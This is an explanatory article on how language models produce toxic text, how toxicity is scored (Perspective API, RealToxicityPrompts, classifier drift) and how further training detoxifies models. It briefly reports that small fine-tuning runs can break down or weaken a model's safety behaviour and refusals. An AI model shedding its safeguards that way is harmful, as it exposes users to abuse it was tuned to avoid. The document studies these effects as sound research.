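# Detoxification of language models, and how pre-training and quantization affect toxic output

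## What do toxicity, detoxification, checkpoints and quantization mean?

Language models are neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from very large collections of text, much of it from the web. Web text includes insults, slurs, threats and hateful claims, so a model trained on it can produce them too. Toxicity is the usual research term for rude, insulting, threatening or hateful content. Detoxification is any change to a model, or to the procedure for generating text from it, that makes such content less frequent in its output. Researchers also use the word for rewriting an existing rude sentence as a neutral one. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes a collection of more than 10,000 English sentence pairs for that task.

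### One model, from web pages to a laptop

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The soup was too", the word "hot" might get 0.3, "salty" 0.2 and some swear word 0.001. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it and runs the model again. Because the draws are random, the same prompt (the text the model starts from) can produce several harmless continuations and an abusive one.

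How often a model produces toxic text depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. The program keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to make up 90 per cent of the probability, and draws from those. This would most likely exclude the swear word in the soup example before the draw.

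Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token which actually came next in the training text gets a higher probability. For a text of $N$ tokens the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and perplexity is $e^{L}$, the exponential of that average loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a fair choice among 20 tokens. Studies of detoxification use it to check that a politer model still predicts ordinary text well.

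A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developers save at one point during training. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The smaller version has about seven billion weights. Pre-training, the first and by far the longest stage, uses a corpus of roughly six trillion tokens, mostly from the kinds of source that other open models use, with a large body of academic PDFs added. Two shorter stages then produce the base model, one on 100 billion tokens that the team chose for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the other on 50 billion tokens that extend the length of text the model can handle.

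Toxicity first enters a language model through its pre-training corpus. Gehman and colleagues found a significant amount of toxic material in the web text used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Developers can filter out such text before pre-training, or continue pre-training on cleaner text afterwards.

A base model continues whatever text it receives. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or may add more questions, as if continuing a web page of exam exercises. Post-training, meaning all training after pre-training, turns it into a chat model. Olmo 3 Instruct was post-trained in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one, and reinforcement learning rewards answers, including ones that a program can check. *Answering in the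 User's Variety* (2026) lists the four public checkpoints from this process: base, fine-tuned, preference-tuned and final. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such series of checkpoints from Olmo and Apertus, another open model family, to follow a change in behaviour step by step. A toxicity test can be run on each checkpoint in the same way.

All such comparisons need caution. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in the second stage, before post-training began. "Base model" therefore refers only to a stage in training, and a recent base model may already have been trained on many examples of helpful answers.

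Post-training can lower toxicity if the example answers are civil and the more civil answers are preferred. Later fine-tuning can raise it again, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model. Dan and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language was enough to break down a model's safety behaviour in other languages.

Other detoxification methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates text. One blocks certain words. Another, activation steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output) to change its behaviour.

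Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits per number. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The notation W4 means 4-bit weights, and W4A8 means 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. Engineers nearly always quantize a model after training it. They call this "post-training quantization", where "post-training" does not refer to fine-tuning on conversations. Quantization isn't meant to change what a model says, but the rounding alters nearly every weight slightly. This shifts the model's output probabilities and may make an insult more or less likely.

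### What counts as toxic

Most studies of language models leave the definition of toxicity to a classifier. The de facto standard has been Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores short texts between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make others leave the conversation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) survey 241 papers that use or study the service, and they doubt that this definition is coherent. Toxic posts do not reliably drive people away. In one experiment they cite, removing such posts from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there. The people who labelled Jigsaw's training data also used a looser rule, under which a comment was toxic if it was rude or seemed likely to make others leave, while the published definition requires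 both. A decade of published results relies on Perspective API's scores, but its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

Some sentences are hard to classify under any definition of toxicity. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) includes the test sentence "Sh*t, I forgot my keys", which contains profanity but no hostility. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025) has a similar case from software development, where a programmer calls a technical chore a "pain in the ass". Sentences can also be hostile without profanity, so a list of banned words would flag the programmer's complaint but miss the claim that members of some group "belong in a zoo".

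Quotation is even harder to judge, because a sentence that repeats an insult in order to call it hurtful contains the whole insult. Röttger and colleagues tested the version of Perspective available at the time on their sentences. It was right on 98.0 per cent of the harmless swearing and 85.0 per cent of the implicit insults, but on only 15.6 per cent of the sentences that quote hate in order to denounce it. Their test concerns hate speech, which is abuse that targets a protected group or its members and is narrower than toxicity. A correct verdict on the sentence about forgotten keys therefore means only that it is not hateful. It could still be considered toxic, and someone who wants a civil customer-service bot may well want to count it.

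Some groups have reclaimed slurs that were used against them. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of "queer", once widely considered a slur and now a term of self-identification that outsiders may also use. Other reclaimed words remain acceptable only from members of the group. Perspective judged 28.4 per cent of the reclaimed slurs in HateCheck correctly. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, tested two other classifiers on examples that annotators had classed as harmless. The Dolma project's classifier flagged 7.81 per cent of them as toxic, and HateBERT flagged 31.16 per cent. The choice of classifier would therefore affect how much of this speech remained in a filtered training corpus.

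An obvious remedy is to ask the community concerned. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, did so with 300 posts that contain one of three slurs, and the members of each community disagreed among themselves. The three groups scored 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited from networks of AI researchers, and the team does not claim that the result generalises. Still, it suggests that choosing the right annotators would not produce a single right answer. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, later gave the same posts to four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, and none agreed reliably with the community's labels. Some of that disagreement must come from the labels, since no system can agree with people who disagree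 this much with each other.

Toxicity is harder to judge in text from a language model because the text has no author with an identity or a reputation. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that human raters were unsure how to rate a reclaimed slur when they knew a machine had written it. They were equally unsure about sarcasm, quotation and neutral reporting on war or crime.

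Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that a text has no toxicity of its own. Toxicity, in their view, arises when an audience takes a message, in its context, to violate a norm and experiences stress as a result. A vicious message in Chinese sent to someone who reads no Chinese is therefore low in toxicity in that exchange. This definition fits conversations between people rather well, but it is hard to apply to experiments in which language models generate thousands of continuations that no one will ever read. The paper still accepts ordinary classifiers as a way to estimate how strongly a text would violate norms in an assumed context. The toxicity score of a generated sentence seems to be, at most, an estimate of this kind.

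### Recognising, producing and refusing

A language model that can recognize toxic text may or may not tend to produce it without being asked, or produce it on request. Each of these three behaviors needs its own test.

Recognition is a classification task. The experimenter gives the model a text, asks whether it is toxic, and compares the answers with human labels. Researchers can also bypass the model's answers by training a linear probe, a linear classifier that tests whether the model's internal activations encode a concept such as toxicity. If the probe is accurate, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it when generating text.

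Measuring how much toxic text a model produces requires a continuation test. In RealToxicityPrompts, for instance, the model receives the first half of a sentence from the web, and a classifier scores several of its continuations for toxicity. Such a test contains no requests; the model only continues the text.

A model refuses when it declines to carry out a request. To measure refusal, researchers submit harmful requests, such as a request for a threatening letter, and count how many the model turns down, often using another model to do the counting. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems in Chance and Chang's audit, gives three yes-or-no verdicts: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It needs all three because one verdict doesn't determine the others. Polite instructions for breaking into a house are harmful, even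 though they contain no rude words, and they are not a refusal. A model that answers a request for a cruel joke with a gentle one has neither refused nor produced anything toxic. A refusal that quotes a slur might get a high toxicity score from a classifier that scores only the words.

The literature blurs these distinctions often enough to cause problems. Dan and colleagues separate classification from continuation when they sort the available datasets, but they treat attacking a model's safety behaviour and eliciting toxic text as two views of one problem. That is reasonable for a request to write insults, but it fits less well with a result they cite, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless data to teach it a new language and its refusals weakened. This result doesn't show whether the model's ordinary continuations became ruder. Chance and Chang ran into the same mismatch when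 they included WildGuard in a study of recognition. They had to read its verdict "harmful request" as a judgement that a slur was derogatory, although its designers built it mainly for conversations between people and chatbots.

### Why open models keep the question alive

Toxicity is still a concern even though commercial chat models rarely insult their users, because many people work with weights they have downloaded, often from someone other than the original developer. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Models with fewer than ten billion weights made up about three quarters of the downloads. Downloads measure use only loosely, because automated software inflates the count and a company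 can download a model once and serve it to a million customers.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that among each week's most popular models, the quantized share of downloads rose from 3.8 per cent in 2024 to 12.2 per cent in 2025. Three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. These figures include image generators and other kinds of model, so the numbers for language models alone may differ. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Eighteen derived directly from IBM's release, thirteen by quantization and five by fine-tuning.

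When a developer releases a base model alongside its chat model, the base model lacks any detoxification done in post-training. Fine-tuning by a third party can weaken or remove that detoxification from the chat model, and a 4-bit copy runs on weights that differ slightly from the ones the developer tested. People who use or adapt these models often cannot check the training data either. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with disclosed and available training data drew 79.3 per cent of downloads up to 2022 and under 40 per cent in 2025.

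## How is toxic output measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Most published toxicity figures for language models come from continuation tests modeled on RealToxicityPrompts. Later work has kept the two summary numbers that Gehman and colleagues introduced with it, but often uses different settings. Both numbers depend on the number of continuations sampled, the sampling method, and the version of the classifier, as well as on the model itself.

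### How RealToxicityPrompts works

The prompts come from OpenWebText, a public corpus of about eight million English web pages linked from Reddit. Only 2.1 per cent of its documents score 0.5 or more on Perspective API, so a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. Gehman and colleagues therefore sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half (about twelve tokens) as the prompt, and scored both halves again. About 22,000 prompts counted as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic.

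Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more, but fewer than a quarter of the prompts did. So at least 27,000 of the prompts labelled "non-toxic", more than a third, are the openings of toxic sentences. These prompts are a much harder test than the openings of ordinary sentences would be.

The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation, and Perspective scores each continuation without its prompt. Write $s(x_{p,i})$ for the score of the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$, $P$ for the set of prompts, and $k$ for the number of continuations. Expected maximum toxicity is then

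$$\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ \max_{1 \le i \le k} s(x_{p,i}),$$

and toxicity probability is

$$\mathrm{TP} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1 \le i \le k} s(x_{p,i}) \ge 0.5\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Some benchmarks prefer the toxic fraction, which is simply the share of all continuations that score as toxic.

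In 2020 the small version of GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on the non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on the toxic ones. Its toxicity probabilities were 0.48 and 0.88. GPT-3, more than a thousand times larger, had almost the same figures. So did CTRL, a model from the same period, when Gehman and colleagues had it write in the style of Wikipedia. These values are now of historical interest only, because the models are obsolete and the version of Perspective that scored them no longer exists.

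### Why the number of draws matters

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, so the share of its text that is toxic can be much lower. If each continuation has a 4 per cent chance of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance that all 25 are harmless is $0.96^{25}$, or about 36 per cent, and the chance of at least one toxic continuation is about 64 per cent. At 1 per cent per continuation, it is still about 22 per cent. In general, the chance is $1-(1-q)^k$, where $q$ is the risk per continuation and $k$ is the number of continuations.

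| Continuations per prompt | At least one toxic, if $q$ = 1% | At least one toxic, if $q$ = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 18% |
| 25 | 22% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 98% |

A fourfold improvement in the model's text looks threefold with 25 sampled continuations and much smaller with 100. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of continuations. Gehman and colleagues measured it at 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100 when GPT-2 generated text without a prompt.

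Published results differ in how many continuations they draw per prompt. HELM, a widely used benchmark suite from Stanford, draws only five for each of 1,000 prompts, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Even the original paper mixes sample counts. For PPLM, a slow method that steers GPT-2 during generation, Gehman and colleagues drew 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. They reported a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, against 0.23 for a GPT-2 that they had pre-trained further on non-toxic text. With 25 draws, PPLM's figure would be about 0.37 if every prompt carried the same risk, but would stay close to 0.17 if a few prompts carried nearly all of it. PPLM probably did reduce toxicity, since plain GPT-2 scored 0.48, but its lead over further pre-training may come from the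 smaller number of draws.

Two models with the same toxic fraction can have very different toxicity probabilities. Suppose 4 per cent of each model's continuations are toxic. If one model's toxic text is spread evenly over all prompts, its toxicity probability is 64 per cent. If the other's is confined to a tenth of the prompts, where 40 per cent of its continuations are toxic, its toxicity probability is 10 per cent. A study that reports both numbers gives readers a much better idea of how the toxic text is spread across prompts.

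Temperature also has to match. Before drawing each token, the program raises every probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If "hot" is 300 times as likely as a swear word at a temperature of 1, it is 90,000 times as likely at 0.5 and only about 17 times as likely at 2. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so all 25 continuations are identical and expected maximum toxicity falls to the average score of a single continuation.

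Toxicity scores also depend on the length of the continuation. A longer continuation has more room for an insult, while 20 tokens often give a reader too little context to judge. A fixed cut-off can also split a word, so "assess" may be cut to "ass" and scored as a swear word. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that agreement between Perspective and human raters tended to improve with longer continuations.

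### What a score of 0.9 means

Gehman and colleagues treat a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. On that reading, a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it is not necessarily a worse insult. A mild but unmistakable swear word can score higher than a veiled threat. Expected maximum toxicity, usually described as a worst case, is the highest of these probabilities among 25 texts and does not measure how severe the worst text is.

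Hartmann and colleagues object that the scores are not calibrated to anything in the real world, because Jigsaw normalised them on data that was half toxic and half non-toxic. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. A score of 0.9 could be a sound probability in a half-and-half mixture and badly misleading elsewhere. If the classifier responds to toxic and harmless texts just as it did in that mixture, but only 4 per cent of the texts are toxic, Bayes' rule gives

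$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.04}{0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.96} \approx 0.27.$$

When only 1 per cent of the texts are toxic, a text with the same score of 0.9 has about an 8 per cent probability of being toxic. A successful detoxification method lowers the share of toxic texts, so high scores should become less reliable as the method improves.

Gehman and colleagues checked 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88 per cent of them. On 100 texts from GPT-2, agreement fell to 80 per cent, and the correlation between their judgements and the scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, researchers at DeepMind had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model, deliberately including many with high scores. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Many were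 false alarms triggered by the name of a group. In the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

In the same study, Perspective's scores and the human ratings, averaged over whole models, put the methods in largely the same order, which is a reason not to discard the scores altogether. A large drop in the average score therefore probably reflects a real improvement, at least when the same version of the classifier scored both models. Small differences between two models that already score very low are weaker evidence of improvement. Taking the maximum of 25 scores also picks out the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless continuations, a model that never writes anything toxic will still have a toxicity probability of about 22 per cent.

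### Other prompts and other classifiers

RealToxicityPrompts mostly catches open rudeness in English. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen* to cover hostility expressed without rude words. They collected benign and hateful example sentences about 13 minority groups, showed them to GPT-3 a few at a time, and had it write more of the same kind. This produced 274,186 statements, 98.2 per cent of them free of profanity and slurs. ToxiGen mainly tests how well classifiers recognise toxic statements. The classifiers the team tried missed some hateful statements and flagged some harmless ones, such as "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong".

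Researchers can also use ToxiGen's statements as prompts and score the model's continuations, but the dataset's labels are rough. A statement is labelled toxic if the examples used to prompt GPT-3 were toxic, regardless of what GPT-3 wrote. In a check on 125 prompts, human annotators confirmed 67.7 per cent of the statements labelled toxic that came from ordinary sampling. The dataset also leaves out insults to individuals and hostility towards groups other than the 13 it covers.

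*BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) was designed to compare how models write about different groups of people. It uses 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, covering professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. The researchers replaced names with neutral placeholders before scoring, so that the classifier's reaction to a name would not affect the result. The classifier rated fewer than 0.5 per cent of the texts as toxic. Dhamala and colleagues suggest that encyclopaedic openings seldom provoke abuse, or that their classifier, trained on online comments, works poorly on such text.

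With so few toxic texts, comparisons between groups are unreliable. Prompts about atheism had the highest toxicity rate of any religious category, 0.574 per cent, but the figure seems to be based on two sentences. BOLD's measures of sentiment and of regard towards a group are more informative, and a low toxicity score on BOLD is little evidence of how a model behaves when a prompt is provocative. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also warns that BOLD may inherit the cultural biases of English Wikipedia, on which it relies.

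For other languages, Dan and colleagues list RTP-LX, with prompts in 28 languages that human writers adapted to each culture, and PolygloToxicityPrompts, with 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. They also describe TET, a set of 2,546 prompts that its developers selected from a million real conversations with language models. These prompts are closer to how people use chat models than half-sentences from web pages are.

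Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most common open alternative to Perspective for scoring output. Its English model is also known as Toxic-BERT. Other researchers score output with moderation models or ask a general-purpose language model to judge it. The table below draws mainly on Hartmann and colleagues' comparison.

| Scorer | What gets a high score | What it misses or gets wrong | Can someone repeat the score later? |
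|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Rude or insulting wording of the kind found in online comments | Speaker, target and context; anything after the first 501 characters | No, once the service closes |
| Detoxify / Toxic-BERT | Much the same, learned from Jigsaw's public datasets | Friendly or joking profanity; all but seven languages | Yes, with a saved copy of the weights |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Content in thirteen fixed categories | Rudeness outside those categories | Not reliably, because the model behind the name "latest" can change |
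| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Breaches of a written policy supplied with the text | Whatever the policy omits | Yes, with the same weights and policy |
| A general language model as judge | Whatever its instructions describe | Local norms; its confidence may not match its accuracy | Only with fixed weights, instructions and settings |

Language models are attractive as judges of toxicity because they need no training examples and can take context into account. Dan and colleagues report that these judges generalise well but are poorly calibrated and handle region-specific norms inconsistently. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also affect what counts as toxic, so two studies with different instructions may be measuring different things even if both report a toxicity rate.

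All of these classifiers can also fail on text unlike their training data. Most were trained on comments written by people, and a language model's continuations differ somewhat from those comments. Garbled text from a heavily quantized model probably differs even more.

### What happened when researchers scored the same text again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving users a version number or access to the old model. Updates made sense because slang and coded insults change, but they meant that the same sentence could get different scores in different years. Researchers could not tell whether a change in scores came from the language model or from Perspective.

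Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49 per cent reduction, but from their counts it is 46 per cent. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The dataset was built with 25,000 full sentences in the top quarter of the scale, but after rescoring that quarter held about 5,000.

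They then examined HELM, which had been running for only about six months. Its developers had tested 37 models and stored their scores, so models added at different times had been scored by different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored continuations, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 of the 37 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd.

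Changes to Perspective distort comparisons most when a paper compares its new method with old results. UDDIA, a detoxification method accepted at a conference a few months earlier, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 per cent, but the newer Perspective gave the same text 23.6 per cent. UDDIA's baseline scores came from an older paper and an earlier version of the classifier. Because later versions were generally more lenient, a new method scored today has an advantage over baselines scored years ago even if it does not reduce toxicity. The shift also varied by method. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic after rescoring and GPT-2 with further pre-training looked less toxic, so no single correction factor would correct the old scores.

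Many studies score new continuations with the newer classifier but still divide the prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look safer than they do when the prompts are rescored too, especially on toxic prompts. The old toxic group contains thousands of prompts that the newer classifier would count as harmless, and these lower the group's average toxicity score.

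They mainly recommended publishing every continuation with its score and the date of scoring, and rescoring old continuations before any comparison. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they proposed that the maintainers rescore a fixed control set each time, so that a change in its scores would reveal a change in the classifier. Researchers will soon be unable to follow this advice with Perspective. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help to users who need to move elsewhere. Once the service closes at the end of the year, nobody will be able to use it to score a new model or check an old result.

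Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, mainly as a fixed reference for comparing a successor. The archive contains only scores and record identifiers, so users have to find the texts themselves, and it cannot score new texts. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers alongside them. They want anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish its instructions and settings. They also ask Jigsaw to release the old models and annotation guidelines.

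Using a saved copy of Detoxify would solve the problem of drift, but it would preserve Jigsaw's idea of toxicity along with its mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops being valid. They would like a successor to report how much people disagree about a text, so that a contested sentence is not mistaken for a moderately toxic one. That seems to me a good goal for the field, but it would require many more human labels than today's classifiers use.

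### When the same classifier trains and grades the model

Detoxification methods usually need a classifier, either to choose training text or to steer generation. If the same classifier then scores the result, its mistakes count as successes. For example, if it misses a certain kind of veiled insult, selecting for low scores will remove open insults but leave the veiled ones, or even make them more common, and the final score will still look excellent. If it wrongly flags harmless text in a dialect, the loss of that text will also look like progress.

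Hartmann and colleagues describe this loop at several points in detoxification research. Perspective's scores were used to label data for training classifiers and steering methods, to filter companies' pre-training data, and then to evaluate the resulting models. They concede that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature review, and they did not run an experiment to measure its size.

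In ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues used a classifier, HateBERT, to steer GPT-3 as it generated text. They steered it towards wording that HateBERT scored as harmless when the examples in the prompt were hateful, and as toxic when they were benign. With hateful examples, steering lowered the average human rating from 3.75 to 2.97 on a scale from 1 (benign) to 5 (very offensive). But across both kinds of examples, steering raised the share of sentences that HateBERT misjudged from 16.8 to 26.4 per cent. Optimising against a classifier can therefore make text less toxic while making the classifier less reliable, and HateBERT's own scores would have exaggerated the improvement.

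In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, DeepMind's researchers filtered text during generation with a separate classifier, so that Perspective would not score text it had selected. But they used Perspective to filter the training data because it best matched the automatic test. The strongest combinations of methods cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01, and most of the remaining high scores for these heavily detoxified models were false alarms.

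Even the separate classifier was not fully independent, because it was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset whose labels Jigsaw collected. Two networks trained on similar judgements are likely to make the same mistakes. An independent check needs a different network, labels from a different source, and human raters who don't know which method produced each text.

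## How does further training make a model less toxic?

Further training changes a model's weights so that toxic continuations become less likely. The finished model runs without a filter or second model, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the detoxified version. These methods all need a signal that separates toxic text from other text: a collection of clean text, a deliberately toxic copy of the model, a classifier's score, or pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the experiments below date from before 2025 and used models that are now obsolete, so their results are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how a current model would behave.

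### Continued training on non-toxic text

The simplest method, called domain-adaptive pre-training (DAPT), is to continue pre-training with the usual next-token loss on text that a classifier has scored as harmless. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in 2020, using the 2 per cent of OpenWebText documents with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores.

In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) tested domain-adaptive training on five models with between 126 million and 530 billion weights, all pre-trained on the same mixture of 15 English datasets. Before detoxification, the models' toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts were between 57 and 59 per cent. The largest model was over 4,000 times the size of the smallest and predicted text far better, with a perplexity of 6.3 against 17.8, but it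 was about equally toxic. The team concluded that toxicity comes from the training data, not the size of the model. Their experiment supports the point about size better than the point about data, because they never varied the pre-training corpus.

They also had the model write the clean text itself. The model generated 100,000 documents, and they fine-tuned it on the half that Perspective scored as less toxic. In the most effective variant, they split each of the least toxic documents from an earlier batch in two and used the first halves as prompts, which led the model to write more text of that kind.

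Training the model with 1.3 billion weights on text it had generated lowered its toxicity probability from 59 to 37 per cent. Filtered web text lowered it only to 43 per cent, although that training set was three times as large. Perplexity rose from 10.2 to 11.2 with the model's own text and to 10.4 with web text. Wang and colleagues think the model's own text works better because it covers what the model is already likely to write, so training acts directly on those tendencies.

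A third training set raised toxicity slightly, to 61 per cent. It contained online comments that human annotators had labelled non-toxic, but on average these scored much higher for toxicity than the model's filtered text. A non-toxic label may therefore not be enough, and the training text probably has to be less toxic than what the model would otherwise have written.

Both kinds of text worked less well on larger models, as the toxicity probabilities show:

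| Weights | Before | After filtered web text | After the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% |

Training the largest model for five passes over its own text instead of three lowered its toxicity probability to 39 per cent, but perplexity rose to 9.6 and average accuracy on nine language tasks fell by 5.8 points. Doubling the amount of text lowered the toxicity probability to 41 per cent with much less harm to the model's performance. Another method trains only adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into the network, and leaves the original weights fixed. With adapters, the largest model reached 41 per cent at a perplexity of 7.2, compared with 43 per cent and 7.9 when all the weights were trained. Adapters had no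 clear advantage on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Continued training does little when the prompt itself is abusive. On the toxic prompts, it lowered the largest model's toxicity probability only from 88 to 80 per cent. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* that this is because clean training text contains nothing like a toxic prompt, so the model doesn't learn how to continue one harmlessly. When they removed the toxic items from a fine-tuning mixture for Llama-7B, a Meta model from 2023, the toxic share of its continuations on ToxiGen fell only slightly, from 23.0 to 21.9 per cent.

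Wang and colleagues used Perspective both to select the training text and to score the results, so they also asked 187 crowd workers to rate continuations from 19 models. The models' average human ratings correlated with their Perspective scores at 0.97. This supports the ranking of the models but is weaker evidence about the scores of individual texts. For each prompt, the workers also saw only the continuation that Perspective had scored highest out of 25.

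### Moving the weights away from a toxic copy

Task arithmetic, a method from 2023, uses hateful text as its training data. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on such text, records how each weight changed, and moves the original weights a short distance the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{detox}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\lambda$ sets the size of the step. If a weight rose from 0.500 to 0.520 in the toxic copy and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the detoxified model gets 0.498. The method doesn't require training the original model, but it assumes that an opposite change in the weights has an opposite effect on the text, which is roughly true for small steps at best. The toxic copy has also learned other features of its training text, such as short sentences and sloppy spelling, and the subtraction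 moves the model away from those too.

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, tested task arithmetic to compare it with their own method, using 25,150 hateful sentences to make the toxic copies. Toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.68 to 0.44 for OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, but stayed at 0.42 for LLaMA-2 7B. The right step size, $\lambda$, also differed between models. At 0.14, the value they chose for OPT, the generated text had a perplexity of 26 for OPT, 73 for LLaMA-2 and 276 for Falcon-7B.

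The comparison somewhat disadvantaged task arithmetic. For each model, the team chose a $\lambda$ that kept perplexity no more than 10 per cent above UniDetox's worst value on that model. For LLaMA-2, this limit gave a $\lambda$ of only 0.04, which may be why task arithmetic had no effect.

ProFS, a method from 2024, identifies a subspace of directions associated with toxicity and projects the weights away from it. For a single direction, given by a vector $u$ of length 1, the general formula for projecting a weight matrix $W$ is

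$$W' = W - u u^{\top} W.$$

The projection removes the part of each column of $W$ that lies along $u$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If a column is $(3, 4)$ and $u$ is $(1, 0)$, the column becomes $(0, 4)$. A projection needs no step size, but the researcher must choose how many directions to remove, and anything else the model encodes along them is also lost. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues describe ProFS as a refinement of editing in weight space, but did not include it in their experiments.

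### Distilling a detoxifying text from GPT-2

Task arithmetic needs a toxic copy of every model it treats. UniDetox needs only one, a toxic GPT-2 XL, because it converts the difference between the copy and the original into text that can train any model. It generates this text by contrastive decoding, which compares the two models' probabilities for each possible next token:

$$s(x_t) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

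Suppose the text so far is "The soup was too". If both models give "salty" a probability of 0.2, its score is 0. A swear word with a probability of 0.001 in the original and 0.02 in the toxic copy scores about −3. Sampling according to these scores favours words that the toxic copy is less likely to use than the original. The scores alone would produce odd text, because a very rare word can also score highly, so the program allows only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely one.

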